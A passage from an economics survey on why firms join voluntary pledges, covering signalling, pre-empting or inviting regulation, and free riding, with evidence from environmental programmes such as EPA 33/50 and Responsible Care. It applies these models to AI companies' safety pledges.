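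The argument fails if any step fails. If publishing costs the equivalent of 1.5 points, the developer that scored 4 stays silent, because publishing would raise its standing only from 3 to 4. Outsiders must also know that a silent company has a result it could have published. And the company must be able to prove what it reveals, which is possible for a test score but not for a promise about next year. An audited certificate is therefore closer to the case Grossman and Milgrom analyzed than a pledge signed at a summit.

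Audiences may also be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback about what had been withheld. For pledges, this suggests that outsiders judge a company less harshly for staying out when a pledge is new than when they have seen how earlier refusals turned out.

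Philip Bond and Yao Zeng offer a different explanation for silence in *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). A company may not know which audience it is facing, and audiences may want opposite things, as when one investor might like a risky company and another a steady one. Revealing an extreme position would please one and put off the other, while silence gets a moderate response from both. Bond and Zeng show that if companies dislike risk enough, only those between the two extremes disclose their positions. They cite studies in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and restaurants with the best hygiene ratings did not display them.

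On this account, a company that does not sign could be either unusually careful or unusually careless. Outsiders can infer more from its absence when the sponsor has invited every comparable company and all the others have accepted.

### Refusal as a signal

Some companies may want outsiders to notice that they have refused to join. Lenox calls companies that meet high standards but stay out of their industry's programme "loners". He reports, citing a fund manager, that some Wall Street analysts associated members of Responsible Care with overcautious management. A small, clean and ambitious company might therefore have damaged its standing with investors by joining.

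Spence's condition also applies to refusing a pledge, which signals independence only if it hurts an independent company less than it hurts others, as it would if the others relied on government contracts or a regulator's goodwill. An AI developer that releases its models for anyone to modify might refuse a pledge in order to reassure outside programmers that it won't restrict later releases. A rival planning to close its models would gain less from those programmers' trust and would still annoy the pledge's sponsor by refusing. Meta's refusal to sign the EU code for general-purpose AI could be read as such a signal.

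But a company that can't meet the standard can also refuse and say it did so on principle. Outsiders need other evidence, such as published test results, to tell the two apart, so refusal is a better signal for a company with a known record than for an obscure one.

### What makes a promise costly to break

The law can penalize a company for breaking a pledge even when the pledge's sponsor can't. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive commercial practices in general terms. The European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC* (2005), which covers dealings between businesses and consumers, specifically addresses codes of conduct. Breaking a commitment in a code that a company has agreed to follow can be a misleading practice, but only if the commitment is verifiable and "firm" rather than "aspirational". The company must also have told consumers that the code binds it,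 and the practice must be likely to lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

Falsely claiming to have signed a pledge is riskier, because the European Union treats such a claim as unfair in all circumstances. It treats displaying a quality mark without permission the same way. A company that wants credit for a pledge at little legal risk therefore has reason to sign it, and to choose one with aspirational commitments.

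Legal exposure can make a pledge informative in the way Spence requires, because a firm, checkable promise is much riskier for a company that doesn't expect to keep it than for one that does. Vague wording removes this difference. If nobody can establish whether a company has broken its promise, the size of the penalty doesn't matter.

Watermarking, which means hiding a detectable mark in AI-generated content, is a good example. The 2023 White House pledge mentions it, and Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, argue that companies can win credit with little effort by announcing a watermark without letting outsiders test it. They ran a small test of four industry systems, with five outputs from each. A company using any of these systems could truthfully say that it watermarks its output, but the marks differed in how well they survived simple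 changes. For text and audio, the detectors found the mark in 9 of 10 original outputs but in only 1 of 20 altered versions, which had been changed in ways such as paraphrasing or a different playback speed. For images and video, they found it in all 10 originals and 19 of 20 altered versions.

Binding law can be as vague as a voluntary pledge. Nemecek and colleagues point out that California's transparency law and the EU's AI Act both require robust marking only as far as it is "technically feasible", and that nobody has yet set a threshold for robustness.

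A careful company may word a pledge vaguely in good faith because it doesn't know what it will be able to achieve. The EU's code on labelling AI-generated content names no marking technique because no single technique yet has all the properties required by law. But a developer can volunteer more than the code requires. It could state the detection rate it expects to reach after routine edits and give outsiders the means to test it, which a careless rival would find risky to copy.

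## Models of pledges that forestall, shape or invite regulation

Customers and insurers can treat one company better than another, but a law usually applies to a whole industry. In some economic models, companies make voluntary efforts to prevent such a law, while in others a company makes them to bring one about.

### Doing just enough

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) start from the fact that citizens who want a factory to pollute less have to find one another, raise money and campaign before legislators will act. In their model, companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether organising is worth the money and effort. If they organise, they and the companies lobby against each other, and the lobbying determines how strict the law is.

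Companies that look ahead will cut just enough to make organising not worthwhile for citizens. The illustrative numbers here adapt a simpler model from Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, which treats the industry as a single decision-maker. Suppose a law would require a cut of 10 units, and citizens value each unit at 1. A cut of z units costs the industry z²/20, so a cut of 10 costs it 5. Organising costs citizens 1, and if they organise, the law is certain to pass.

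If the industry does nothing, citizens organise at a cost of 1 and win a law that requires a cut of 10, which leaves them with a net gain of 9. If the industry voluntarily cuts 9, a law could add only 1 more, so citizens have no reason to campaign. The industry then pays about 4.05 instead of 5. If organising costs 6, a voluntary cut of only 4 is enough to prevent a campaign, and the industry pays 0.8. The industry can therefore keep citizens out of politics with a weaker pledge when organising is harder for them.

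Maxwell and colleagues compare companies that cut pollution to forestall regulation with a business that wants to keep a competitor out of its market. The business normally tries to make entry less rewarding. Cutting pollution, by contrast, makes citizens better off even if they go on to campaign for regulation, but it leaves them less to gain by campaigning.

When voluntary action keeps citizens out of politics, neither side is therefore worse off than if the industry had done nothing. The industry acts only if that is cheaper than facing the law. Citizens refrain from organising only if they would gain nothing more by it, and the voluntary cut has not made organising any worse for them. In the example, citizens get 9 either way and the industry keeps the whole saving. If a campaign has only a 90% chance of success, both gain. The industry then has to cut about 8.9, which costs it 3.95 instead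 of an average of 4.5, and citizens get 8.9 for certain instead of an average of 8.

The result depends on the voluntary cut being an investment that the industry can't reverse, as Lyon and Maxwell assume. If a company can drop its promise after citizens decide not to campaign, as an AI developer can by rewriting its own safety protocol, citizens may end up with less than they would have won by campaigning. The result also requires that citizens know what companies are actually doing, and that the people who decide whether to organise represent everyone who is harmed.

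The law in this comparison is also one that citizens have to pay to obtain. The net benefit to society, measured as citizens' benefits minus the industry's costs, is 4.95 for the voluntary cut of 9 and 4 for the law after subtracting the cost of the campaign. It would be 5 for a law that needed no campaign.

A campaign can also show legislators how serious a problem is. Lyon and Maxwell's *Astroturf* presents a separate model in which self-regulation makes other groups' lobbying less informative. If citizens stay quiet because a pledge has partly satisfied them, legislators may wrongly conclude that the remaining harm is small.

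Companies can also try to influence legislators. A legislature may agree to change an extreme status quo but deadlock over a moderate one, because every proposal loses a vote it needs. *Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics* (Baron, 2014) models a company threatened only by legislation, which regulates itself just enough to produce this deadlock. The company can also lobby, and it chooses between lobbying and self-regulation partly on cost. When activists draw the attention of pivotal legislators' voters to the issue, lobbying becomes more expensive, so the company lobbies less and regulates itself more.

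### Bargaining under a threat

A government that sponsors a pledge can negotiate its terms. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), Segerson and Miceli modelled a pledge as a bargain between a regulator and a company. The regulator and the company both know that a law may follow if they fail to agree.

In this example, the costs and benefits are the same as before, but legislation needs no citizens' campaign. If talks fail, there is a 50% chance of a law that would cost the company 5, so the company will accept any pledge that costs it up to 2.5. This corresponds to a cut of up to 7.1. The regulator cares about benefits minus costs, which would be 5 under the law and 2.5 on average if talks fail, so it will accept any cut of at least 2.9. The table gives the range of cuts both would accept at three levels of threat.

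| Chance of a law if talks fail | Smallest cut the regulator will accept | Largest cut the company will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| 80% | 5.5 | 8.9 |

Segerson and Miceli found that with a single company, a deal that benefits both sides always exists. A likelier law generally produces a stricter pledge, but bargaining power matters too. The pledge is the figure on the right if the regulator can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the figure in the middle if the company can. A pledge to cut 6 might come from a 50% chance of a law and a government with strong bargaining power, or from an 80% chance and a government with weak bargaining power. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a pledge's strictness how likely the company thought a law was.

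A pledge may also cost less than a law because it lets companies choose their own methods. If the same cut costs a fifth less under a pledge, a company facing an 80% chance of a law will accept the full cut of 10. Segerson and Miceli conclude that a sufficiently likely law can produce the ideal level of protection, but that this outcome is not guaranteed.

Companies can improve their position by acting before negotiations with the regulator begin. In the model in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010), the regulator has to work to get a law passed, for instance by gathering evidence. If a company has already made some improvement, the regulator has less to gain from a law and puts less effort into it. This weakens the threat of legislation, so the regulator can only negotiate a weaker pledge. Fleckinger and Glachant find that early self-regulation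 makes society worse off when a negotiated agreement follows, but better off when the regulator can only legislate.

This result depends on what the regulator can influence. If its efforts affect how strict the law is but not how likely it is to pass, early self-regulation makes no difference to welfare. Still, the model offers a reason why a company might publish its own safety policy shortly before a government asks for one.

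A company can also sign with no intention of complying. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) assumes that a regulator can punish a broken pledge only by starting the legislative process afterwards. Suppose a law would cost a company 100, plus 20 for lobbying to soften it. If the company counts next period's costs at 90% of today's, it will keep a pledge that costs up to 108, which is more than the law itself, because it also saves on lobbying. If it counts them at 50%, it will keep only a pledge that costs no more than 60, but it may still sign a more demanding one, ignore it and benefit from the delay. A company racing its rivals to release a product is likely to give little weight to future costs.

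### Weak threats and weak promises

If companies sign pledges to avoid a law, a pledge signed when no law is likely should be nearly empty, unless they have some other reason to sign. Lyon and Maxwell describe this as the prevailing view among economists and policymakers. They quote a 2003 OECD report that argued many voluntary schemes would perform better with a real threat behind them.

Lyon and Maxwell reply that a stronger threat can lead to less voluntary effort. We can see why by varying the chance that the campaign succeeds in the earlier example, where citizens pay 1 to organise.

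| Chance that a campaign succeeds | Voluntary cut that prevents the campaign | Cost of that cut | Average cost of waiting | Cheapest choice for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | Do nothing, since citizens won't campaign |
| 15% | 3.3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | Make the cut |
| 50% | 8.0 | 3.20 | 2.50 | Wait and risk the law |
| 90% | 8.9 | 3.95 | 4.50 | Make the cut |

When a campaign has a 15% chance of getting a law passed, citizens are already close to giving up, and a small concession is enough to discourage them. At 50%, the industry would have to concede most of what the law requires to avoid a law that may never pass, so it prefers to take the risk. At 90%, the law is so likely that the industry benefits from making a slightly weaker pledge instead. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that as an issue matures and a law becomes more likely, companies may volunteer early, pause, and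 volunteer again shortly before legislation.

This explains why companies make promises when a law is unlikely, but not why they would make strong ones. The 15% threat produced only a third of the cut that the law would have required. The objection therefore applies more to the content of pledges than to their existence. If companies pledge to forestall a law, we would expect a modest threat to produce a modest pledge, but companies that merely promised what they were already doing would also make modest pledges.

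Lyon and Maxwell also consider an industry that doesn't know how expensive it is for citizens to organise. In one of their simulations, greater uncertainty raises the voluntary cut from 64% to 74% of what the law would require, because the industry wants to be safe even against a well-organised group. In another, where organising is cheaper on average, greater uncertainty lowers the cut from 90% to 78%. But in both simulations a campaign has a 90% chance of success once it starts, so neither shows that a weak threat can produce a strong pledge.

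The strength of a regulatory threat depends on both how likely the law is and how much it would cost the company. To a company that judges risks by their average cost, a 5% chance of losing $10 billion is as bad as a 50% chance of losing $1 billion. An AI developer that fears a ban on its most profitable product could therefore have good reason to sign an expensive pledge even if it thinks a ban is unlikely.

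Sometimes, however, a government offers a pledge because it has already failed to pass a law. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that programmes offering companies publicity and modest technical help may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made a tax impossible. Companies then have little regulation left to forestall, so they are more likely to join for the publicity and help.

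### Free riding on a forestalled law

Models that treat the industry as one decision-maker leave out the free-riding problem that comes with forestalling regulation. Segerson and Miceli noted that free riding makes a pledge less likely when several companies are involved. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2003) examined whether a pledge could survive free riding.

In their simplest example, two identical companies each emit 10 units of pollution. The government wants total emissions of 16 and threatens a tax of $4 a unit if the companies don't reach that target voluntarily. With the tax, each company would cut its emissions to 8 and make $64 in profit. If both sign the pledge, each cuts to 8 and pays no tax. If only one signs, it has to cut to 6 to meet the target by itself. The table lists company A's profit first, then company B's, in dollars.

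| | B signs | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| **A stays out** | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

Each company would rather the other one signed. But if B refuses, A does better to sign and earn $84 than to let the tax reduce its profit to $64. Exactly one of them therefore signs. In a larger industry, the signatories end up being the smallest group whose members do no worse under the pledge than under the tax. Each member knows that if it left, the pledge would collapse and the tax would follow. If no company would gain by meeting the target alone, it can also happen that nobody signs.

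The pledge meets the target but wastes money, because one company cutting 4 units loses $16 in profit, whereas two companies cutting 2 units each would lose $8 in total. For companies to gain from pledging, the threatened policy must also cost them more than the pledge does. A tax does, because companies would pay it on the pollution they still emit. If the threat were a rule requiring each company to cut to 8, the companies would gain nothing by making the same cut voluntarily.

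In Dawson and Segerson's model, signatories make up for whatever the other companies fail to do, because the government has set a target for the industry as a whole. Most AI pledges have no industry-wide target. Each company promises to test its own models, and none tests the models of a competitor that hasn't signed. Such a pledge may still make a law less likely, and the following example illustrates how that affects the incentive to sign.

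Suppose an industry has five companies. A law would cost each of them 100 and has a 50% chance of passing. Signing a pledge costs a company 20, and each signature cuts that chance by 6 percentage points.

| Signatories | Chance of the law | Average total cost to a signatory | Average total cost to a non-signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | 50 |
| 1 | 44% | 64 | 44 |
| 2 | 38% | 58 | 38 |
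| 3 | 32% | 52 | 32 |
| 4 | 26% | 46 | 26 |
| 5 | 20% | 40 | – |

If all five sign, the chance of the law falls by 30 points, which saves each company 30 for a cost of 20. But only 6 of that 30 comes from the company's own signature, so it is 14 better off not signing, whatever the others do. As a result, none signs, and each faces an average cost of 50 instead of 40.

Now suppose that officials will relent only if all five companies sign, and that the chance of the law otherwise stays at 50%. If the other four have signed, the fifth company's signature is worth the full 30 to it, so it pays the 20. The same is true for each company, because every signature is decisive. If officials would drop the law altogether once all five signed, each company would gain 30 after paying for the pledge.

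Requiring every company to join doesn't guarantee success. A company that expects another to refuse would pay 20 for nothing, so it also refuses. Officials can reduce this fear by having the chief executives meet in person, or by agreeing that no company is bound until all have signed.

Both remedies work better in a small industry. If each company is 98% likely to sign, independently of the others, all five companies in a small industry will sign about 90% of the time, but all fifty in a larger one will sign only about 36% of the time. A single company's signature is also more likely to influence legislators when there are few companies, especially if it dominates the industry. If the law would cost one of the five 400, its signature would save it 24, and it would sign alone as long as the pledge still cost it only 20.

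If a pledge needs every company's signature, each company has a veto. *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000) derives a "toughest firm principle", under which the company with the most aggressive attitude to environmental control essentially determines the outcome of negotiations. Officials may therefore have to accept a text that suits the most stubborn company.

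The ultimatum must also be believable. If officials are likely to be satisfied when four of five companies sign, each company will want to be the one that doesn't. But officials may have a political reason to insist on all five, because in the survey experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, pledges reduced demand for regulation most when every company in an industry had joined. The White House went ahead with its 2026 AI accord without Microsoft or Amazon, so companies invited to sign the next one may doubt that the outcome depends on their signature.

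### Inviting a law that hurts rivals

A company can benefit from a law that imposes higher costs on its rivals than on itself. Steven Salop and David Scheffman made this argument in a 1983 paper on the ways a company can raise its rivals' costs, one of which is regulation. When a rule raises a competitor's production costs, the competitor sells less or charges more, and the company with lower compliance costs can gain customers.

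*A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) shows how voluntary effort could help bring about such a rule. In the model, two companies can use an old, dirty technology or a clean one that may cost more. One company, the leader, can use the clean technology more cheaply than its rival, perhaps because it holds a patent. The government wants to require the clean technology only if it is cheap. Only the companies know the cost, and the government initially thinks it is too likely to be high to justify regulation.

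The table shows profits calculated from Denicolò's formulas for one of his numerical examples, rescaled so that each company earns 100 when both use the dirty technology. Each cell gives the leader's profit, then the rival's.

| | Both dirty | Leader switches alone | A rule makes both switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean technology is cheap | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 156, 25 |
| Clean technology is expensive | 100, 100 | 56, 127 | 127, 14 |

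The leader profits from the rule whether the technology is cheap or expensive, so the government can't trust its claim that compliance is cheap. The government can learn more from whether the leader switches early. If the technology is cheap, the leader loses nothing by doing so. If it is expensive, switching early costs the leader 44 in the first period, and the rule later brings it only 27 more per period than it earned before switching. Switching early as a bluff therefore pays only if the time under the rule counts for more than about 1.65 times as much as the time before it. Otherwise, a government that sees the leader switch can conclude that the technology is cheap, and it imposes the rule.

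If the future counts for more than that, a leader with expensive technology will sometimes bluff by switching early. The government knows this, so it only sometimes responds to an early switch by regulating. It can still impose a rule that does more harm than good.

In this model the government learns from the leader's actions rather than its statements. Signing a pledge costs little, so a company that wants to show that a rule is affordable has to let the government see it comply before the rule exists. A company that signs a pledge and then does little might still lobby for a law, but it hasn't given the government any evidence that the law would be cheap to obey.

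A company may want a rule even if it has no cost advantage. In another version of the model, an established company faces a newcomer that must pay a fixed cost to enter the market. The rule would raise both companies' costs by the same amount, making entry unprofitable. In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, the established company earns about 72% more as a regulated monopolist than it would sharing an unregulated market. A leading AI developer might similarly tolerate an expensive testing requirement that start-ups couldn't afford.

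Inviting a law avoids the free-riding problem of forestalling one, because the leader gains from the law's harm to other companies and can pay for the signal by itself. But this works only if the leader gains from the rule despite its own higher costs, and if evidence about costs can sway an undecided government. If legislators already think that a rule is affordable and are holding back for other reasons, they learn nothing useful from early compliance.

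Denicolò gives two cases of companies inviting regulation. In the 1980s the oil company Arco developed a cleaner petrol, then tried to shape the law by asking California's air regulator to base its new fuel standards on that petrol. The industry association opposed the standards. The chemical company DuPont began lobbying for tighter limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in products such as refrigerators, when it held patents on substitutes.

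### Telling forestalling from inviting

The best evidence of why a company joined is again what it does when a binding law has a real chance of passing. A company that joined to forestall the law should oppose the bill or try to weaken it, while one that joined to invite the law should lobby for it, even against its own industry association. If the bill's chances fade, a company that wanted the law would need to campaign to revive it.

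Whether a law eventually passes is much weaker evidence. A pledge may have been a failed attempt to forestall the law, or it may have made the law less strict. Companies may also have expected the law and started to comply early, without intending to influence it.

How a company talks about its costs is also a clue to its motive. A forestaller has reason to emphasise how difficult and expensive its voluntary efforts are, while an inviter should publicise how little it spent. An inviter should also want the law to cover companies that would find compliance harder, whereas a forestaller should be trying to persuade them to sign the pledge.

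A company's public praise for regulation in general is weak evidence that it wants to be regulated, since its lobbyists may be opposing each specific proposal. Companies can also change their position, as DuPont did in the mid-1980s, when it broke with an alliance of CFC producers because tighter rules had become a business opportunity.

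## Statistical studies of which companies join

In the models, several motives could lead a company to sign a pledge. To find out which ones matter in practice, economists and political scientists compare companies that joined a programme with eligible companies that didn't.

These studies usually start with a list of eligible companies and record each one's size, pollution, history with regulators and other traits, if possible using data from before the programme began. They then estimate how much each trait changes the chance of joining when the other traits stay the same. If companies that are inspected often are more likely to join than otherwise similar companies, avoiding inspections may be a motive.

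This method can't rule out unrecorded causes. For example, an energetic environmental manager might report more problems to regulators, which attracts inspectors, and also persuade the company to sign pledges. A company may also clean up for its own reasons and join afterwards to get the credit, so a clean record among members doesn't show that the pledge required any extra effort from them.

Much of this research concerns the EPA's 33/50 program, which began in 1991 and aimed to reduce releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The EPA invited specific companies by letter, so researchers know which ones declined. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) lists 10,167 invitations and 1,294 acceptances. The biggest polluters, which were invited first, were much more willing to join. According to Coglianese and Nash,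 64% of companies in the first round accepted, compared with about 13% in later rounds.

To join, a manager only had to write a short letter promising to reduce at least one of the chemicals by any amount, and the EPA didn't check whether individual companies kept their promises. The results are therefore a better guide to pledges that demand little than to strict ones.

### Relief from regulators

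Innes and Sam studied 325 manufacturers, 165 of which joined 33/50. Their financial data came from a database of mostly large, publicly traded companies, which helps explain why half the sample joined, compared with about one in eight of all invited companies. The table compares companies that joined with those that did not, using data from before the programme began, except for the boycott figures, which date from 1992.

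| | Joined | Did not join |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 34,400 | 5,000 |
| Average number of air-pollution inspections, 1989–90 | 13.5 | 2.6 |
| Had an enforcement action, 1989–90 | 42% | 10% |
| Average number of toxic waste sites it might have to help clean up | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| In an industry that faced a consumer boycott | 38% | 25% |
| Made goods for final consumers | 66% | 63% |

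Part of the difference in inspections is due to size, since a company with more factories gets more visits. But after allowing for size, emissions, industry and other traits, Innes and Sam found that a past enforcement action raised the chance of joining by about 12 percentage points. More inspections also made joining more likely. Coglianese and Nash cite a similar finding by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran that chemical plants were more likely to join if the EPA had recently inspected them.

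The same pattern appears for ISO 14001, although its sponsor is not a government. Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They used inspection records from 1995 and 1996, most of which predate the standard's launch in October 1996. Going from few inspections to many raised a facility's predicted chance of joining from 1.9% to 2.6%. But past penalties and enforcement actions made no clear difference, which is hard to explain if facilities mainly wanted to placate officials.

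Companies that joined 33/50 got regulatory relief, even though the EPA had officially ruled it out. Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995 membership had reduced a facility's inspections by 26% to 37%, depending on the statistical model, and its likelihood of facing an enforcement action by 44%.

These estimates are stronger evidence that regulators rewarded members than that companies joined for the reward. This was the EPA's first formal programme of the kind, so companies had no earlier example to learn from, and inspections of members didn't clearly fall until 1993. The raw figures are also less striking than the estimates. The share of members' facilities inspected at least once a year fell slightly, but the average number of inspections per facility rose by the same amount for members and non-members. Innes and Sam suggest this is because inspectors were paying more attention to large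 companies in those years, and their estimates adjust for size.

### Customers and boycotts

Early research on 33/50 suggested that companies joined to impress customers. Seema Arora and Timothy Cason, in *Why Do Firms Volunteer to Exceed Environmental Regulations?* (1996), found that participants tended to sell directly to consumers and spend heavily on advertising and research. Khanna and Damon, in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (1999), studied the chemical industry and concluded that companies had strong incentives to join, both to gain public recognition and to avoid legal liability and the costs of complying with mandatory rules.

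After adding companies' inspection history, the risk of a boycott and the strength of local environmental groups to the analysis, Innes and Sam found no sign that selling to consumers made a company more likely to join. They also doubt that the public heard much about the programme, since even a researcher had to work to get the names of participants. Still, their test of the consumer motive is crude, because it records whether a company makes consumer goods, not whether its customers care about pollution.

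There is some evidence that companies feared boycotts. In one study, companies were more likely to join if campaigners had called for a boycott of products in their industry, but the estimate was only weakly significant, and only in the most detailed version of the model. No company in the sample faced a boycott, although a company that joins in time may avoid one. Companies in those industries also got more inspections, so it is hard to separate fear of campaigners from fear of officials.

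Bad publicity can prompt a pledge. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* describes an advertisement that named heavy polluters some time before the 33/50 program. The companies featured prominently in it immediately approached the EPA and promised to do better.

Neighbours may influence a company's decision to join more than distant consumers do. Potoski and Prakash found that a facility's predicted chance of adopting ISO 14001 was 1.6% in areas with less educated residents and 3.0% in areas with more educated residents. They suggest that educated residents may better understand what the certificate means, or may demand a cleaner environment.

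Business customers can require their suppliers to be certified. Potoski and Prakash mention that Ford required its suppliers to adopt ISO 14001, but they had no measure of such pressure for each facility. Some of the plants in their sample may have joined because they would otherwise have lost a contract, even though the law did not require certification.

### Whether members were cleaner or dirtier

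Responsible Care tended to attract dirtier companies, whereas careful companies should be the ones to join if a pledge works as a signal of good conduct. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found this by comparing members with non-members in a sample of 1,508 chemical companies in 1990. They measured how dirty a company was by how far its factories' toxic releases exceeded what was normal for factories of the same size in the same line of business. They measured how well known it was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands.

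Members also tended to be larger, better known, more focused on chemicals and in dirtier lines of business. The table shows how much some of these traits matter, calculated from King and Lenox's estimates.

| Company | Chance of membership |
|---|---|
| Average in every respect | 3% |
| Much dirtier than its peers (by one standard deviation) | 5% |
| About eight times as many employees | 9% |
| Known to every student | 25% |

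Fame and size therefore mattered more than dirtiness. This fits the shared-reputation explanation, because a large, famous company that makes mostly chemicals loses most when the public turns against the industry. A diversified company such as General Electric has less to lose because few people think of it as a chemical company, even though it makes a lot of chemicals.

But the trade association required its members to take part in the programme, and many of these companies had joined the association earlier for other reasons, such as lobbying. King and Lenox therefore looked separately at companies that joined between 1991 and 1996, knowing that membership included the programme. These companies were also larger and dirtier than non-members, but fame no longer made a clear difference to whether a company joined.

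Members may also have looked dirtier than they were. King and Lenox warn that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than nonmembers did. A factory that makes more with fewer workers would also look dirty, since the measure of a factory's size is based on its number of employees.

King and Lenox found no rush of dirty companies to join the programme, and the companies that left were not the clean ones. The programme therefore showed no sign of the unravelling that signalling models predict when careless companies can join freely. Clean members may have stayed because they still benefited from the industry's better reputation or valued the association's other services.

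Facilities with middling compliance records were the most likely to join ISO 14001, which involves outside audits. Potoski and Prakash estimate that a facility in breach of air-pollution rules for about half of 1995 and 1996 had a 1.8% chance of joining, compared with about 1% for one that was always or never in breach. Facilities with low emissions were the least likely to join. Audits may therefore deter companies with the worst records, but they don't necessarily make a standard attractive to those with the best.

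The United Nations Global Compact is a much weaker pledge. A chief executive commits the company to ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and the company must then publish yearly progress reports. *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash, 2015) compared members and non-members among almost 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010. Members did better on superficial measures of conduct but worse on those that required costly changes. This suggests that some companies joined for the label without intending to change much, although others may have joined in good faith and then found the changes too expensive.

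### Joining after improvement

Critics suspected that companies joined 33/50 because they had already nearly met its goals. This was possible because the EPA measured reductions from 1988, three years before the programme began. Coglianese and Nash report that companies and trade associations that had already made large cuts argued against a baseline of 1990 or 1991. They also cite an estimate that 28% of the reduction credited to the programme took place between 1988 and 1990.

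However, Innes and Sam's figures don't support the critics' suspicion that companies signed mainly because they had already done the work. Between 1988 and 1990, future members reduced their releases by 18.5%, while companies that later stayed out reduced theirs by 35.5%. Members had cut a larger quantity, but only because they polluted more to begin with. By the critics' reasoning, the companies that stayed out should have been keener to join.

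Members may still have promised cuts that they expected to make anyway. According to Coglianese and Nash, between 1988 and 1991 the EPA proposed or issued rules aimed at almost all of the 17 chemicals, and an international treaty was already phasing out two of them. A company could therefore get a certificate of appreciation for starting early on cuts that the law would soon require.

Innes and Sam estimate that 70% to 85% of the programme's effect on members' emissions came in 1992, its first full year. New equipment takes time to plan and install, so some members probably had their cuts under way when they signed. But the EPA gave members technical help, which may have made quick and cheap improvements possible.

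### The threat of new laws

Researchers can't directly observe how likely companies think a new law is, so they often measure the strength of local environmental groups instead. Where more people belong to such groups, citizens should find it easier to organise a campaign, and companies should have more reason to forestall one.

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested their model and found that toxic releases fell more in states with higher membership of conservation groups. But they used state totals, which don't show which companies made the cuts or whether those companies had signed a pledge. States with many environmentalists may also have stricter inspectors and more demanding customers, so the result is consistent with companies cutting releases to forestall regulation but doesn't separate that motive from other pressures.

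Innes and Sam applied the same idea to individual companies. With other traits held constant, companies were more likely to join 33/50 if they operated in states where more people belonged to the Sierra Club, a large environmental group. They treat this as support for forestalling, but the evidence is fragile. Without the adjustment for other traits, companies that joined were in states with slightly lower Sierra Club membership than those that didn't. The estimated effect also shrinks as a company's emissions rise, and in the most detailed version of their model it is about zero for a company with the average 33/50 member's emissions. This fits poorly with forestalling, because large polluters should have the most reason to fear a new law.

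Potoski and Prakash found no clear link between joining ISO 14001 and the size of environmental groups' membership. One possible reason is that a factory's management certificate does too little to reassure legislators. Facilities were more likely to join in states with stricter rules on hazardous air pollutants, but those rules were already in force. Potoski and Prakash think factories there needed good management systems anyway, which made the certificate cheaper to get.

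Companies that join at different times may have different motives. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009, *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*) studied Climate Challenge, a programme that the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry set up to limit greenhouse gas emissions. They treat joining as part of a collective strategy to influence government policy. Late joiners were more likely than early joiners to cooperate only symbolically, without making real changes. Early joiners faced more political pressure in their home states and had closer ties to the industry's trade association.

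One interpretation is that early joiners needed the programme to look credible enough to keep regulation away, while late joiners could benefit from its existing reputation with little effort. A study that puts all members in one group would miss this difference, and might find a weak average effect of political pressure when the pressure strongly affected some companies and hardly affected others.

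The timing is not conclusive, though, because companies that can cut emissions cheaply may also join sooner. Early joiners would then do more because it costs them less.

### Why larger rewards did not attract more members

Coglianese and Nash compared programmes instead of companies. They rated 29 EPA programmes on how hard they were to join and how much they offered members. The most generous programmes tended to have the fewest members, which is odd if companies want relief from regulation. Coglianese and Nash attribute this to stricter screening. The three programmes with the toughest entry requirements all offered large benefits, and tougher programmes had fewer members on average.

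In the three case studies, programs that offered more regulatory relief had fewer participants. About 1,300 participants joined 33/50, which officially offered only recognition. Performance Track offered modest regulatory relief and had about 550 members, while Project XL offered exemptions from specific rules and reached about 50 agreements in its first five years. Developing a Project XL proposal cost early participants an average of about $350,000.

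Some of the rewards for joining were smaller than they sounded. The EPA estimated that two of the main regulatory exemptions in its Performance Track program would save the average member about $1,350 a year. To join, a facility had to fill in a 22-page application, pass a check of its legal record and commit to four environmental improvements. About ten times as many American facilities were certified to ISO 14001, which had similar requirements but offered no regulatory relief.

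These programmes differed in many ways besides entry requirements and rewards. The most popular one, with about 13,000 members, teaches schoolchildren about the dangers of the sun. One of the least popular, with three qualifying businesses, offers faster approval to companies that develop new chemicals. There are far more schools than chemical companies, so the first programme had many more potential members. Coglianese and Nash found one closer comparison, between two awards for air quality in schools that offered similar benefits. The easier award had 54 members and the harder one had 44. The difference is in the expected direction but too small to prove much.

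The programmes that offered more regulatory relief were also harder to enter, so their low membership doesn't show that companies are indifferent to such relief. A company could join 33/50 just by sending a letter, and could hope for fewer inspections in return.

### Share prices when companies join

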